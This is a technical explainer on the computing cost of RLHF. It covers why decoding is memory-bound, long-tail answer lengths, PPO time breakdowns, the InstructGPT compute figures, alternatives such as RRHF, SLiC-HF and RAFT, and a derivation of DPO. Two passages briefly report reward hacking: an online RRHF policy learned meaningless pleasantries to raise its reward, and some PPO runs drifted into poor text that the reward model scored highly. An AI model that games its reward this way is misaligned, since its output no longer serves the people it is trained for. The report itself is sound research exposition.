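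Increasing the batch size further helps less. Each additional answer adds 0.13 ms of cache reading to the average step, about three times as long as its arithmetic would take at the peak rate. Decoding with this model therefore remains memory-bound at any batch size. Long answers also limit the batch size. At 32,768 tokens per answer, an 80 GB GPU that holds the weights has room for only three caches. Both limits are less severe for models with smaller caches.

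Measured decoding speeds fit this account. Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Accelerating Long-Tail Generation in Synchronous RLHF Training via Adaptive Tensor Parallelism*, timed Llama 3.1 8B with each copy of the model split over two A40s, an Nvidia GPU with about a third of the A100's memory speed. A single answer took 15.4 ms per token. Reading 16 GB of weights at the two GPUs' combined rated speed would take 11.5 ms, so memory reads can explain most of that. With a batch of 128, a step took 24.4 ms, only 59% longer. (The batch size counts answers across all the GPUs. If Zhao and colleagues spread them over eight, each pair handled 32.)

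Gholipour, Assuncao and colleagues (2026), in *TAILROLL*, found a similar pattern on Huawei's Ascend processors. With 256 requests running together, each decoded at half the speed of a request running alone, so total output was 128 times as high. *Truncated Proximal Policy Optimization* (2025) reports 84 arithmetic operations for each byte read from memory over a whole PPO generation stage. Generating a single answer with 16-bit weights allows about one operation per byte. By Nvidia's ratings, the H800 GPU that the paper uses for comparison needs roughly 300 to keep its arithmetic units fully occupied, so memory was still the limit even though batching had closed much of the gap.

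### Waiting for the longest answer

In practice, answers end at very different points, and the batch shrinks as they finish. In the example with 64 answers, we assumed for simplicity that they all end at the same token.

Suppose 63 of the answers have 1,000 tokens and one has 8,000. The first 1,000 steps take 15.4 seconds, as before. The remaining 7,000 steps extend only the long answer, at about 8 ms each, and take another 57 seconds. These steps produce 10% of the tokens but take 79% of the generation time. Generation's share of the iteration time rises from 21% to 53%.

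Real batches can be this uneven. Zhao and colleagues trained Llama 3.1 8B on a set of mathematics problems, where 11% of the answers exceeded 8,000 tokens and 2% exceeded 16,000. At that rate, a batch of 128 contains almost three answers over 16,000 tokens on average. Depending on the maximum length, the system spent 46% to 82% of its generation time on the last unfinished answer. With a limit of 16,000 tokens, throughput per GPU was 13.7 trillion operations per second while most answers were still being generated, and fell to 0.11 trillion near the end. Even 13.7 trillion is less than a tenth of an A40's rated peak.

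Chat answers are shorter but also vary in length. *RLHFSpec* (Wang, Yang and colleagues, 2025) examined a million real chatbot conversations, in which the median answer had 378 tokens and 5% of answers had more than 1,373. In *SortedRL* (2026), 80% of a batch of 512 answers finished within 3,000 tokens, while 5% could run to the token limit.

A public chatbot has less trouble with this because new requests keep arriving. With continuous batching, the next request in the queue takes the place of each finished answer. In ordinary PPO training, the queue runs out because the policy must finish the current batch of prompts and be updated before it can start the next.

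Moving answers between GPUs recovers some of the lost capacity. Wang and colleagues describe a moment when one copy of the policy was generating 24 answers at a combined 1,453 tokens per second, while another was generating its one remaining answer at 103. Moving five answers from the first copy to the second raised their total output from 1,556 to 2,180 tokens per second.

However, even a perfectly balanced batch has to wait for its longest answer. Gholipour and colleagues express this as a lower limit on generation time,

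$$t_{\min} = \max(\bar b,\, L),$$

where $\bar b$ is the average working time per copy of the model and $L$ is the time that the longest answer takes. In all their workloads $L$ was the larger of the two. The median generation stage finished within 1.4% of the limit in every configuration they compared, so there was almost nothing for better scheduling to gain while $L$ stayed the same. They confirmed this with a scheduler that knew every answer's length in advance, which finished within 0.2% of the time of the ordinary one. Balancing the load can still help indirectly, because a long answer decodes faster when it has fewer neighbours.

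In these experiments, the copies were idle for between 17% and 57% of their total time. This figure counts a copy as busy even when it is working on a single answer. *BubbleSpec* (2026) treats GPUs with no work and GPUs with too little work as separate kinds of waste, and the idle fraction measures only the first.

Adding GPUs does little to speed up generation of the longest answer. *Fast LLM Post-training via Decoupled and Fastest-of-N Speculation* (2025) reports that generation takes 70 to 80% of training time in typical runs. If doubling the number of GPUs halved generation time, training would run 1.5 to 1.7 times as fast, but the measured speedup was only 1.2 to 1.3 times.

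### Why the measured shares disagree

Wang and colleagues put generation at more than 68.4% of RLHF's running time. *SRT* (2026) found an average of 65% across four algorithms on a 1.5-billion-parameter model. The share was far lower, 31%, in a recent PPO run by Li and colleagues.

| Source | Training | Generation's share of time |
|---|---|---|
| Li and colleagues | PPO, 4 billion parameters, answers up to 5,120 tokens | 31% |
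| Gholipour and colleagues | GRPO-style training, 14 and 32 billion parameters | 50–76% |
| Zhao and colleagues | 8 billion parameters, batches of 128 | 64–82% |
| *SRT* | 1.5 billion parameters, four algorithms | 65% |
| Wang and colleagues | RLHF with four models | over 68% |
| *Fast LLM Post-training* | Typical post-training runs | 70–80% |

Yan, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *OPPO*, found GPU utilisation below 40% during generation on three types of Nvidia GPU, the A40, A100 and H200. This figure measures how fully the GPUs are used during generation, not how much of an iteration generation takes.

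Li and colleagues published a full breakdown of their run with a trained critic, so we can compare its time with its computation. The run comes from the paper that proposes reward-free policy optimisation. It had no separate reward model or reference model, and it made one update per batch. Each update counts as $8N$ because the run used gradient checkpointing.

| Operation | FLOPs per token | Share of arithmetic | Median seconds | Share of time |
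|---|---|---|---|---|
| Generate | $2N$ | 9% | 181 | 31% |
| Recompute old probabilities | $2N$ | 9% | 43 | 7% |
| Run the critic | $2N$ | 9% | 38 | 7% |
| Advantages and copying weights | – | – | 6 | 1% |
| Update the policy | $8N$ | 36% | 160 | 27% |
| Update the critic | $8N$ | 36% | 151 | 26% |
| Whole step | $22N$ | 100% | 582 | 100% |

The number of arithmetic operations predicts the relative time of every stage except generation quite well. An update should take four times as long as a forward pass, and the measured ratios are 3.7 for the policy and 4.0 for the critic. Generation needs as many operations as recomputing the old probabilities but took 4.2 times as long. With about 3.9 million tokens in each step, the policy update ran at roughly 97 trillion operations per second on each GPU, and generation at 21 trillion.

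A plausible explanation for generation's low share is the combination of large batches and a tight length limit. Each step generated 1,024 answers on eight GPUs, eight times as many as Zhao and colleagues generated on the same number. The average text, including the prompt, had about 3,800 tokens, so an answer that ran to the limit of 5,120 was not much longer than the rest. More than a quarter of the answers reached the limit, so many of them ended together and no single one ran on long after the others. The absence of a reward model and a reference model doesn't explain the low share, because their forward passes, at around 40 seconds each, would have lengthened the step to about 660 seconds and reduced the share further, to 27%.

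Two of Gholipour and colleagues' workloads also suggest that uneven answer lengths raise generation's share of the time more than long answers do. On competition mathematics with a limit of 8,192 tokens, the median answer had 5,434 tokens, and generation took 66% of the time. On a mixed set of tasks, the median was only 366 tokens, but one answer in a hundred exceeded 6,269, and generation took 76%. Long answers add time to scoring and updates as well as generation, while a few very long answers among short ones add mostly to generation.

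Generation's share of the step time also depends on how many models are trained. When Li and colleagues froze the critic, generation took about as long as before, 176 seconds, but its share rose from 31% to 42% because the step had become shorter. GRPO has no critic, so generation's share tends to be higher in GRPO runs too. GRPO also compares several answers to the same prompt. *To Critic Or Not To Critic* points out that when all of them receive the same reward, the policy learns nothing from them and the system can skip the update, although it has already spent time generating them.

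More passes over each batch would lower generation's share of the step time. If Li and colleagues had updated both models four times on every batch, with each update taking the same time, the step would have taken about 1,515 seconds and generation would have accounted for 12% of it. Reusing samples this way was PPO's original advantage over simpler policy-gradient methods, but training does not always remain stable with it. In Li and colleagues' records of earlier experiments, 23 of 29 runs with more than one update per batch became unstable, compared with 8 of 45 runs with a single update. The runs also differed in other settings, such as the reward and the batch size, so the difference can't be attributed to the number of updates alone.

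When a model uses tools, part of the time goes to running its commands in a sandbox, an isolated computing environment, rather than to generation or training. *To Critic Or Not To Critic* measured this at 2.6 seconds per turn. The paper's GPU-time totals exclude idle periods, so they are useful for comparing algorithms but lower than the time someone renting the GPUs would pay for.

In Li and colleagues' breakdown of PPO's running time, the critic's predictions and updates together took 189 seconds, slightly more than the 181 seconds for generation. Removing the critic while continuing to sample would have saved about as much time in that run as removing generation.

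### Total work and sequential depth

Besta and colleagues compare PPO with its alternatives using two standard measures from parallel computing. Work is the total number of operations, and depth is the length of the longest chain of operations in which each needs the result of the one before. Adding processors can spread out the work but cannot shorten the chain, so depth sets a minimum running time.

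The table applies the $2N$ and $6N$ rules to Besta and colleagues' formulas for PPO, GRPO and DPO. They assume that GRPO still uses a reward model. They also don't count a separate pass for old probabilities, so PPO comes to $20N$ here.

| | PPO | GRPO | DPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Generation | $2N$ | $2N$ | – |
| Scoring by frozen models and the critic | $6N$ | $4N$ | $2N$ |
| Updates | $12N$ | $6N$ | $6N$ |
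| Total work per token | $20N$ | $12N$ | $8N$ |
| Successive passes needed to generate $T$ tokens | $T$ | $T$ | – |

DPO runs each stored answer through both the policy and the reference model but updates only the policy. This makes it similar to SFT with one extra forward pass, and Besta and colleagues call it "SFT-like, but not free". The figures are per token, so they don't measure the compute used in a complete run. DPO processes two answers for each preference pair, while GRPO needs several answers to each prompt, which can cancel its saving per token.

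PPO does two and a half times as much work per token as DPO in this count, but for an answer of 1,000 tokens it needs several hundred times as many successive passes. It needs about 1,000 forward passes in succession to write the answer, one more to score it if the three scoring models run at the same time, and a forward and a backward pass for the updates. DPO needs only a few successive passes, whatever the length of the stored answers.

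How long an iteration takes depends on parallelism as well as depth. Thousands of answers can go through their chains in parallel, and with enough of them the GPUs spend most of their time on work, as they did in Li and colleagues' run. Besta and colleagues argue that generation need not be the bottleneck of the whole system, mainly because the stages can overlap. A system can send finished answers to the reward model and the critic while longer ones are still decoding, and when the batch is too large to generate at once, it can score the first group while generating the second. This overlap requires extra memory, because the KV caches of unfinished answers have to stay in place while the other models run.

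Overlap can only hide operations that don't depend on the unfinished answers. In Li and colleagues' run, the two forward passes before the updates took 81 of 582 seconds, so hiding both would have saved at most 14% of the time. *Fast LLM Post-training* reports that RLHFuse, a system built around this kind of overlap, made training only 3% faster when the limit on answer length was high. *SortedRL* also finds that the benefit shrinks as answers get longer. Yan and colleagues report training 1.8 to 2.8 times as fast, but their system also carries unfinished answers over into the next iteration, so an update doesn't have to wait for the longest answer.

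## Why did researchers look for methods without reinforcement learning?

Computing cost was one of several reasons. The researchers who proposed replacements for PPO in 2023 objected to its memory use and the time it spends generating text, but also to its unstable training, the number of settings that need tuning, and the difficulty of implementing it correctly. OpenAI had already run PPO on a model 25 times as large as the 7-billion-parameter models that many of these researchers used, and had described the cost as modest.

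### What PPO cost OpenAI

Ouyang and colleagues reported the computation for the largest InstructGPT model in petaflop/s-days. One petaflop/s-day is a thousand trillion operations per second for a day, or $8.64 \times 10^{19}$ operations.

| Training run, 175 billion parameters | Petaflop/s-days | Share of pretraining |
|---|---|---|
| Pretraining GPT-3 | 3,640 | 100% |
| SFT | 4.9 | 0.13% |
| PPO with pretraining data mixed in | 60 | 1.6% |

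PPO took about 12 times as much computation as SFT but less than 2% as much as pretraining. Ouyang and colleagues concluded that spending more on aligning existing models was more cost-effective at the time than training larger ones, at least for the tasks of OpenAI's customers.

Most of the 60 petaflop/s-days probably didn't go on PPO itself. PPO had made the model worse at some standard language tests, and to limit the damage the team mixed in ordinary pretraining text, with eight pretraining examples for each of the 256,000 answers that the policy generated. If every example filled the model's context of 2,048 tokens, the $6N$ rule gives

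$$8 \times 256{,}000 \times 2{,}048 \times 6 \times 175 \times 10^9 \approx 4.4 \times 10^{21} \text{ FLOPs},$$

or 51 petaflop/s-days. That leaves about 9 for generating the answers and training on them. The SFT figure supports the assumption about length: 16 passes over 12,725 examples of 2,048 tokens come to 5.1 petaflop/s-days, close to the published 4.9, although the average prompt had only about 400 tokens.

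By this estimate, PPO itself used less than twice as much compute as SFT. But the SFT run in the table made 16 passes over the data, while PPO started from a model trained for only two passes, which took roughly 0.7 petaflop/s-days. PPO used about 13 times as much compute as that shorter run. The ratio of 12 depends so heavily on the pretraining mix and the number of SFT passes that it is a poor guide to how much compute PPO needs relative to SFT.

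OpenAI also reduced the computing needed by using a reward model and a critic of 6 billion parameters each. Ouyang and colleagues explained that 175-billion-parameter reward models were less stable to train, which made them worse starting points for the critic, and that using models of that size would have greatly increased PPO's computing requirements. Scoring with a full-size reward model and running and updating a full-size critic would have added about $10N$ FLOPs per token, or 11 petaflop/s-days by the count above, more than doubling PPO's own part. The critic would have needed 2.8 TB for its weights, gradients and optimiser data, compared with 96 GB at 6 billion parameters. In preliminary experiments, the small models produced equally strong policies.

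### The same method on eight GPUs

A single A100 running at half its rated peak would need 385 days for the PPO run's 60 petaflop/s-days of computation and 64 years for the pretraining run's 3,640. A laboratory that has just paid for pretraining can reasonably call the PPO run modest.

Most academic groups and small companies don't pay for pretraining because they start from a model that someone else has released. For them, it makes sense to compare RLHF's computing needs with those of SFT and with the GPUs they have. Yuan, Yuan and colleagues (2023) worked with eight 80 GB A100s in *RRHF*, and Dong, Xiong and colleagues (2023) had eight 48 GB A40s in *RAFT*. Both teams trained 7-billion-parameter models and proposed replacements for PPO.

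Memory can prevent such a group from running PPO, however little compute PPO needs relative to pretraining. A run that exceeds the GPUs' memory stops, whereas a slow run eventually finishes. Four 7-billion-parameter models need 80.5 GB per GPU on eight GPUs with stage 2 sharding, before activations, and an A40 has little more than half of that. Dong and colleagues ran out of memory when they tried PPO, even with 16-bit numbers, and had to use LoRA. They ran out again with a 7-billion-parameter reward model and used one with 3 billion parameters instead.

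### The reasons given in 2023

Four papers from April and May 2023 proposed to replace PPO: RRHF, RAFT, DPO and a Google method that Zhao, Joshi and colleagues (2023), in *SLiC-HF*, described. The introduction to the DPO paper runs several complaints together. Rafailov and colleagues call RLHF "a complex and often unstable procedure" and object to "sampling from the LM policy in the loop of training", with its "significant computational costs". Across the four papers, one can separate five complaints:

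- PPO holds several large models in memory. Zhao and colleagues point out that, for a given amount of memory, this reduces the size of the largest model that a team can train.
- PPO generates text during training, which makes every optimisation step slower.
- PPO training is less stable than supervised training, as Dong and colleagues stress.
- PPO has many settings to tune. Yuan and colleagues list those for the size of the updates, the design of the reward and the estimation of advantages.
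- PPO is hard to program and to run. According to Zhao and colleagues, coordinating its parts takes "niche expertise".

Only the first two directly increase the computation needed. Instability and tuning add to it when a team has to repeat runs, while engineering effort mostly takes people's time. The four teams were all promoting rivals to PPO and had an interest in listing its faults, but computation was only part of their case. Later accounts tend to give a shorter list. Huang and colleagues (2024) name just two problems that the new methods were meant to solve: keeping three or four models in memory, and generating and scoring answers during training.

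The new methods also differ in which parts of PPO they remove.

| Method | Source of the training answers | Reward or ranking model | Critic | Reference model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | Current policy, every batch | During training | Yes | Yes |
| RRHF | Several models and people, before training | Before training | No | No |
| SLiC-HF, sampled version | SFT model, before training | Before training | No | No |
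| SLiC-HF, direct version | Existing human comparisons | None | No | No |
| RAFT | Current policy, every round | Between training rounds | No | Optional |
| DPO | Existing comparisons | None | No | Yes |

### Ranking answers written in advance

RRHF trains the policy to give better answers a higher probability than worse ones. Before training begins, the team collects several answers to each prompt, from the policy's starting version, from other models or from people, and a reward model or a human ranks them. During training, the policy scores each answer $y_i$ by the average log-probability of its tokens:

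$$p_i = \frac{1}{|y_i|}\sum_t \log \pi_\theta(y_{i,t} \mid x, y_{i,<t}).$$

The loss adds up every pair in which the policy has the order wrong, then adds the usual SFT loss on the best answer:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{RRHF}} = \sum_{r_i < r_j} \max(0,\; p_i - p_j) \;-\; \sum_t \log \pi_\theta(y_{\text{best},t} \mid x, y_{\text{best},<t}).$$

Suppose the better of two answers has an average log-probability of −1.2 and the worse one −1.0. The pair adds 0.2 to the loss, and the update raises the better answer's log-probability and lowers the worse one's. Once the better answer has the higher log-probability, the pair adds nothing to the loss.

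Yuan and colleagues do without a critic by using the answers to a prompt as baselines for one another. They also drop the reference model, reasoning that the answers come from fixed sources rather than from a policy that changes during training. Their program is only about 30 lines longer than an SFT script.

Researchers tested RRHF on Anthropic's dataset of helpful and harmless conversations, starting from Alpaca, a version of Llama 7B fine-tuned to follow instructions. For each prompt, they generated four answers and added the two already in the dataset. The trained model's average reward was −1.03, the same as PPO's, compared with −1.18 for Alpaca before training. Human judges preferred RRHF's answers in 27 cases and PPO's in 25, and called 48 a tie.

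These results depended on the generated answers. When Yuan and colleagues trained on only the two answers in the dataset, the reward fell to −1.31, below that of untrained Alpaca. RRHF therefore still needs generated answers, but it can generate them all before training. Generating the answers took 4 to 6 hours, and training took another 4 to 6.

An online variant of RRHF, which generated answers with the current policy, took about 30 hours. At first its reward rose to 0.34, but the model had learned to produce friendly, meaningless pleasantries. With a KL penalty, the output became sensible again and the reward was −0.86, better than PPO or any offline version of RRHF. Yuan and colleagues nevertheless recommended the offline method for groups with limited resources, because the online one was slower, needed a reference model in memory and brought back settings to tune. This suggests that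 less computation and a simpler procedure mattered more to them than a higher reward.

SLiC-HF works in a similar way, with pairs of answers. Its loss is

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{SLiC}} = \max\big(0,\; \delta - \log \pi_\theta(y_w|x) + \log \pi_\theta(y_l|x)\big) - \lambda \log \pi_\theta(y_{\text{ref}}|x).$$

The first term widens the gap between the two answers' log-probabilities until the preferred answer's is higher by $\delta$. With $\delta = 1$, the preferred answer has to be about 2.7 times as probable as the other. The second term is an SFT loss, weighted by $\lambda$, on a human-written answer or on the best generated one. It keeps the policy near its starting point, as the KL penalty does in PPO, but doesn't need a second copy of the model. Zhao and colleagues also argue that the critic's task is unreasonably hard, since even a person would struggle to judge a summary from its first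 few words.

The direct version of SLiC-HF trains on existing human comparisons without generating any new summaries. In the sampled version, the SFT model writes eight summaries of each Reddit post, and a separate ranking model selects the better and worse ones. Zhao and colleagues measured how often that ranking model preferred each system's summaries to human-written ones.

| Training of the 770-million-parameter model | Preferred to human summaries | Average words |
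|---|---|---|
| SFT | 45% | 24 |
| Further SFT on the best of eight summaries | 65% | 28 |
| SLiC-HF, direct | 83% | 41 |
| SLiC-HF, sampled | 86% | 38 |

The direct version performed nearly as well as the sampled one, but its summaries kept getting longer during training, and the team had to pick a good intermediate version of the model. The sampled version stabilized without this step. Zhao and colleagues suspect that the human comparisons, which cover summaries by other models, were too unlike their own model's text. The percentages probably overstate the sampled version's performance a little, because the same ranking model chose its training pairs.

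The sampled version of SLiC-HF generates roughly as many summaries as the million in OpenAI's PPO run for the same task. The saving comes from generating them all in one round, on as many GPUs as are available, which is possible because the SFT model doesn't change. PPO had to generate its summaries in about 1,950 successive batches because the policy changed after each one.

Zhao and colleagues also report that SLiC-HF needs a quarter of the memory PPO needs for weights during training, which is correct. When gradients and optimiser data are included, PPO with four models of equal size needs 2.25 times as much memory as training one model, so SLiC-HF saves a little over half. The ranking model, with 11 billion parameters, was 14 times as large as the policy. Training it took additional computing, but it never had to share memory with the policy.

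### Sampling without reinforcement learning

RAFT keeps generating new answers and removes most of the rest of PPO. Each round has three steps:

1. The policy writes $K$ answers to each of 2,048 prompts.
2. The reward model scores them, and the program keeps the best answer to each prompt.
3. Ordinary SFT trains the policy on the 2,048 winners for two passes.

The improved policy then generates the answers for the next round, and the rounds continue until the reward stops rising. RAFT is an online method, so its purpose can't have been to avoid generation. With $K = 32$, the policy generates 65,536 answers per round and trains on 3% of them. Training took 10 to 12 rounds, for a total of 650,000 to 790,000 answers.

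RAFT reduces memory use by generating, scoring and training in separate steps, so the GPUs need to hold only one model at a time. Dong and colleagues note that any group able to run SFT on a model can also run RAFT on it. The method has no critic, and the KL penalty is optional. RAFT uses only the ranking of the answers, so the scale of the rewards doesn't matter, which removes one difficulty in tuning.

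RAFT took 5, 6.05 and 7.05 hours to train with $K$ set to 8, 16 and 32. Quadrupling the number of answers per round added only 41% to the time, partly because training then needed fewer rounds. The fastest PPO setting took 8.7 hours. PPO used LoRA while RAFT trained all the weights, which put PPO at a disadvantage in memory but an advantage in arithmetic.

Software that speeds up generation helps both methods. Dong and colleagues claim that PPO may not benefit from it, because PPO's backward pass needs a record of the forward pass. But most systems create that record during the update, by running a new forward pass over the finished answer.

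### What repeated runs add

The cost of one successful run understates what a team spends, because the first attempt seldom succeeds. If one run costs $c$, and the team tries $g$ combinations of settings with $s$ random seeds each, the total is

$$C = g \times s \times c.$$

Dong and colleagues searched over three weights for PPO's KL penalty and two learning rates, six combinations in all. Each run takes at least 8.7 hours, so running every combination once takes at least 52 hours. Running each with four random seeds, which fix chance elements such as the order of the prompts and the choice of sampled tokens, would take almost nine days.

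How a method compares with PPO can also depend on PPO's settings. In human comparisons on 100 prompts, RAFT beat PPO by 66 to 14, with 20 ties, when PPO's KL weight was 0.1. When the weight was 0.05, RAFT's lead shrank to 44 to 32. GPT-4's judgments of the same pairings showed no such narrowing, so the effect may partly be noise.

The program itself can go wrong in many ways. Huang and colleagues, who reproduced OpenAI's summarisation experiment, list more than 20 implementation details. One is dropout, which switches off random parts of a network during training. With dropout on, the policy gives the same token different probabilities in two passes, even when its weights haven't changed. PPO's ratio of new to old probabilities is then not 1 before the first update, as it should be, and the KL penalty becomes unreliable too. Another detail is the choice of end token in SFT. If the program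 uses the same token to end an answer and to pad short texts to equal length, training ignores the end token along with the padding, and the model often doesn't learn to stop. Neither mistake produces an error message, so the team finds out that the model is worse only after paying for the whole run.

OpenAI's original experiment searched for good settings separately for SFT, the reward model and PPO. Huang and colleagues used one learning rate throughout, and trained models of three sizes with four seeds each to show that their results were reliable. But two of the four one-billion-parameter PPO runs drifted into producing badly written text that the reward model scored highly. If half of all runs fail like this, each usable model takes two runs on average.

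Supervised training needs tuning as well. Ouyang and colleagues tried five learning rates for SFT of the 175-billion-parameter model. If all five runs went to full length, they used about 25 petaflop/s-days, well over twice the estimate for PPO itself. Repeated runs multiply the compute any method needs, but they add more for PPO because each run takes more compute and there are more settings to get right.

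Methods that train on stored answers have the further advantage that they can reuse the same answers for every run. At the midpoints of Yuan and colleagues' ranges, RRHF takes 5 hours to generate its data once and 5 hours for each training run, while the online variant takes 30 hours for every run.

| Number of runs | RRHF with stored answers | RRHF with online sampling | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
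| 1 | 10 hours | 30 hours | 3.0 |
| 6 | 35 hours | 180 hours | 5.1 |
| 24 | 125 hours | 720 hours | 5.8 |

A team that reuses stored answers doesn't have to generate new text for each experiment, so the more experiments it runs, the more computing it saves. Experiments that change how the answers are sampled, such as those with a different temperature, still require generating them again.

### How good were the PPO baselines?

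The difficulty of running PPO also weakened the evidence that these methods could replace it. Zhao and colleagues considered PPO hard to implement and tune correctly, so they didn't run it and instead compared SLiC-HF's summaries with ones that OpenAI had published. Human judges preferred SLiC-HF's summaries to those of OpenAI's 6-billion-parameter PPO model by 66% to 34%, but the two systems started from different pretrained models, and SLiC-HF wrote longer summaries. Among summaries of similar length, the two did about equally well.

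Yuan and colleagues ran PPO with settings from a public code library's example for a different model, the 6-billion-parameter GPT-J. Dong and colleagues tuned PPO but left its text-generation settings at the library's defaults and could train it only with LoRA. None of the three teams compared its method with a carefully tuned PPO run that trained all the weights of the same starting model.

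## How does direct preference optimisation replace the RL stage?

Direct preference optimisation (DPO) trains the policy on stored preference pairs, with a loss of the same form as the reward model's. Rafailov and colleagues derived this loss from the KL-penalised objective that PPO maximises. That objective has an exact solution, which can't be computed directly but links every reward function to its optimal policy. They used this link to rewrite the reward model's loss as a loss for the policy.

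### The best policy for a given reward

Fix one prompt $x$. The KL divergence is an average over the policy's own answers, so the objective fits into a single expectation:

$$\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}\Big[r(x,y) - \beta\log\frac{\pi(y|x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y|x)}\Big].$$

Dividing by $-\beta$ turns the maximum into a minimum. Since $r/\beta$ equals $\log e^{r/\beta}$, the reward can then move inside the logarithm:

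$$\min_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}\Big[\log\frac{\pi(y|x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y|x)\,e^{r(x,y)/\beta}}\Big].$$

The denominator is the reference model's probability for an answer, multiplied by a factor that grows with the answer's reward. Over all possible answers these products don't add up to 1, so they are not yet probabilities. Dividing each of them by their sum, $Z(x)$, makes them so:

$$\pi^*(y|x) = \frac{1}{Z(x)}\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(y|x)\,e^{r(x,y)/\beta}, \qquad Z(x) = \sum_{y}\pi_{\text{ref}}(y|x)\,e^{r(x,y)/\beta}.$$

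The quantity to minimise is now $\mathrm{KL}[\pi\,\|\,\pi^*] - \log Z(x)$. The policy has no effect on $Z(x)$, which depends only on the prompt, the reference model and the reward. A KL divergence is never negative and is zero only when the two distributions are identical, so the best policy is $\pi^*$.

Suppose a prompt has only three possible answers, and $\beta = 1$.

| Answer | Reference probability | Reward | Probability × $e^{r}$ | Best policy | Log of best policy ÷ reference |
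|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.500 | 0 | 0.500 | 0.179 | −1.027 |
| B | 0.300 | 1 | 0.815 | 0.292 | −0.027 |
| C | 0.200 | 2 | 1.478 | 0.529 | 0.973 |
| Sum | 1.000 | | 2.793 | 1.000 | |

The best policy gives most of the probability to C, which has the highest reward. It keeps some on A and B because moving all of it to C would add more to the KL penalty than to the reward.

### The sum that nobody can compute

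With three answers, $Z(x)$ takes one line of arithmetic to compute, but for a real model it is a sum over every possible text, and there are far too many to add up.

One could instead estimate the sum by generating some answers with the reference model, scoring them and averaging $e^{r/\beta}$. But with $\beta = 0.1$, an answer that scores one point higher gets $e^{10}$ (about 22,000) times as much weight in that average. A few rare, high-scoring answers dominate the result, and a small sample will usually miss them. The estimate would therefore require generating and scoring many answers for every prompt, which is the work that a less compute-intensive method is supposed to avoid.

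PPO approaches $\pi^*$ by trial and error and never computes $Z(x)$. Rafailov and colleagues argue that subtracting $\beta\log Z(x)$ from the reward would make the gradient less noisy without changing the best policy. In their account, PPO's critic has to learn to approximate this term, which can be difficult. Some earlier teams subtracted the score of a human-written answer, which amounts to estimating the term from a single sample.

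### How the sum cancels

Taking logarithms of the formula for $\pi^*$ and rearranging gives the reward in terms of the policy:

$$r(x,y) = \beta\,h^*(x,y) + \beta\log Z(x), \qquad\text{where}\quad h^*(x,y) = \log\frac{\pi^*(y|x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y|x)}.$$

The log-ratio $h^*$ is positive for answers that the best policy makes more probable than the reference model does.

In the example, answer C has a log-ratio of 0.973, and $\log 2.793$ is 1.027. They add up to 2, C's reward.

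The Bradley-Terry model uses only the difference between two rewards. Both answers in a preference pair respond to the same prompt, so both rewards contain the same term $\beta\log Z(x)$, and it disappears from the difference. For C and B, the difference between the log-ratios is 0.973 + 0.027 = 1, exactly the difference between their rewards. The probability that people prefer $y_w$ to $y_l$ is then

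$$P(y_w \text{ beats } y_l) = \sigma\big(\beta\,h^*(x,y_w) - \beta\,h^*(x,y_l)\big).$$

The best policy $\pi^*$ is still unknown. DPO puts the trainable policy $\pi_\theta$ in its place, which gives the log-ratio

$$h_\theta(x,y) = \log\frac{\pi_\theta(y|x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y|x)},$$

and minimises the negative logarithm of the probability assigned to the labellers' actual choices:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}} = -\,\mathbb{E}_{(x,y_w,y_l)\sim D}\Big[\log\sigma\big(\beta\,h_\theta(x,y_w) - \beta\,h_\theta(x,y_l)\big)\Big].$$

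This is the reward model's loss with the score $r_\phi(x,y)$ replaced by the implicit reward, $\hat r_\theta(x,y) = \beta\,h_\theta(x,y)$. The paper's subtitle, "Your Language Model is Secretly a Reward Model", refers to this substitution. Because both answers are fixed text, the model can be trained by ordinary gradient descent, as in SFT.

Writing the reward in this form does not restrict which preferences the loss can represent. Adding a constant to the rewards of all answers to a prompt changes neither the preferences nor the best policy, so rewards that differ only in this way form a group of interchangeable rewards. Rafailov and colleagues prove that each group contains exactly one reward of the form $\beta\log(\pi/\pi_{\text{ref}})$, provided that the reference model gives every answer some probability. The same cancellation works for rankings of more than two answers.

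### One pair in numbers

A model's log-probability for an answer is the sum of the log-probabilities of its tokens. The values below are for an example pair of answers, with $\beta = 0.1$.

| | Policy | Reference | Log-ratio | Implicit reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chosen answer | −40 | −42 | 2 | 0.2 |
| Rejected answer | −45 | −44 | −1 | −0.1 |

The margin between the implicit rewards is 0.3, so the predicted probability that people prefer the chosen answer is $\sigma(0.3) = 0.574$, and the loss is $-\log 0.574 = 0.55$. At the start of training the policy equals the reference model, so every margin is 0 and every pair has a loss of $\log 2$, or 0.69.

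A margin of 0.3 looks small given that the policy makes the chosen answer about 7.4 times as probable as the reference model did, and the rejected one about 0.37 times as probable. A predicted preference of 90% would require a margin of 2.2, and so a gap of 22 between the two log-ratios. Spread evenly over two answers of 50 tokens each, that gap is 0.22 per token, so the policy would have to make each token of the chosen answer about 25% more probable and each token of the rejected answer about 20% less probable. With a larger $\beta$, smaller changes produce the same margin, so the policy stays closer to the reference model.

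### What an update does

The gradient of the loss is

$$\nabla_\theta\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}} = -\beta\,\mathbb{E}\Big[\underbrace{\sigma\big(\hat r_\theta(x,y_l) - \hat r_\theta(x,y_w)\big)}_{\text{weight}}\;\nabla_\theta\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_w|x)}{\pi_\theta(y_l|x)}\Big].$$

Each gradient descent step on the DPO loss raises the log-probability of the chosen answer relative to the rejected one. The gradient weights each pair by the probability that the implicit reward assigns to preferring the rejected answer, so pairs that the policy orders wrongly have more influence.

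| Margin | Predicted preference for the chosen answer | Loss | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| −3 | 5% | 3.05 | 0.95 |
| 0 | 50% | 0.69 | 0.50 |
| 0.3 | 57% | 0.55 | 0.43 |
| 3 | 95% | 0.05 | 0.05 |

The reference model's log-probabilities are constants, so they drop out of the differentiation and affect the update only through the weight. Without the weight, nothing would keep the policy close to its starting point. Rafailov and colleagues tried unlikelihood training, an existing method that raises the probability of chosen answers and lowers that of rejected ones without this weighting. The trained model's summaries of Reddit posts consisted largely of the word "when" repeated. A log-probability has no lower limit, so if the updates never weaken, training can keep lowering the log-probabilities of rejected answers long after those answers have become improbable.

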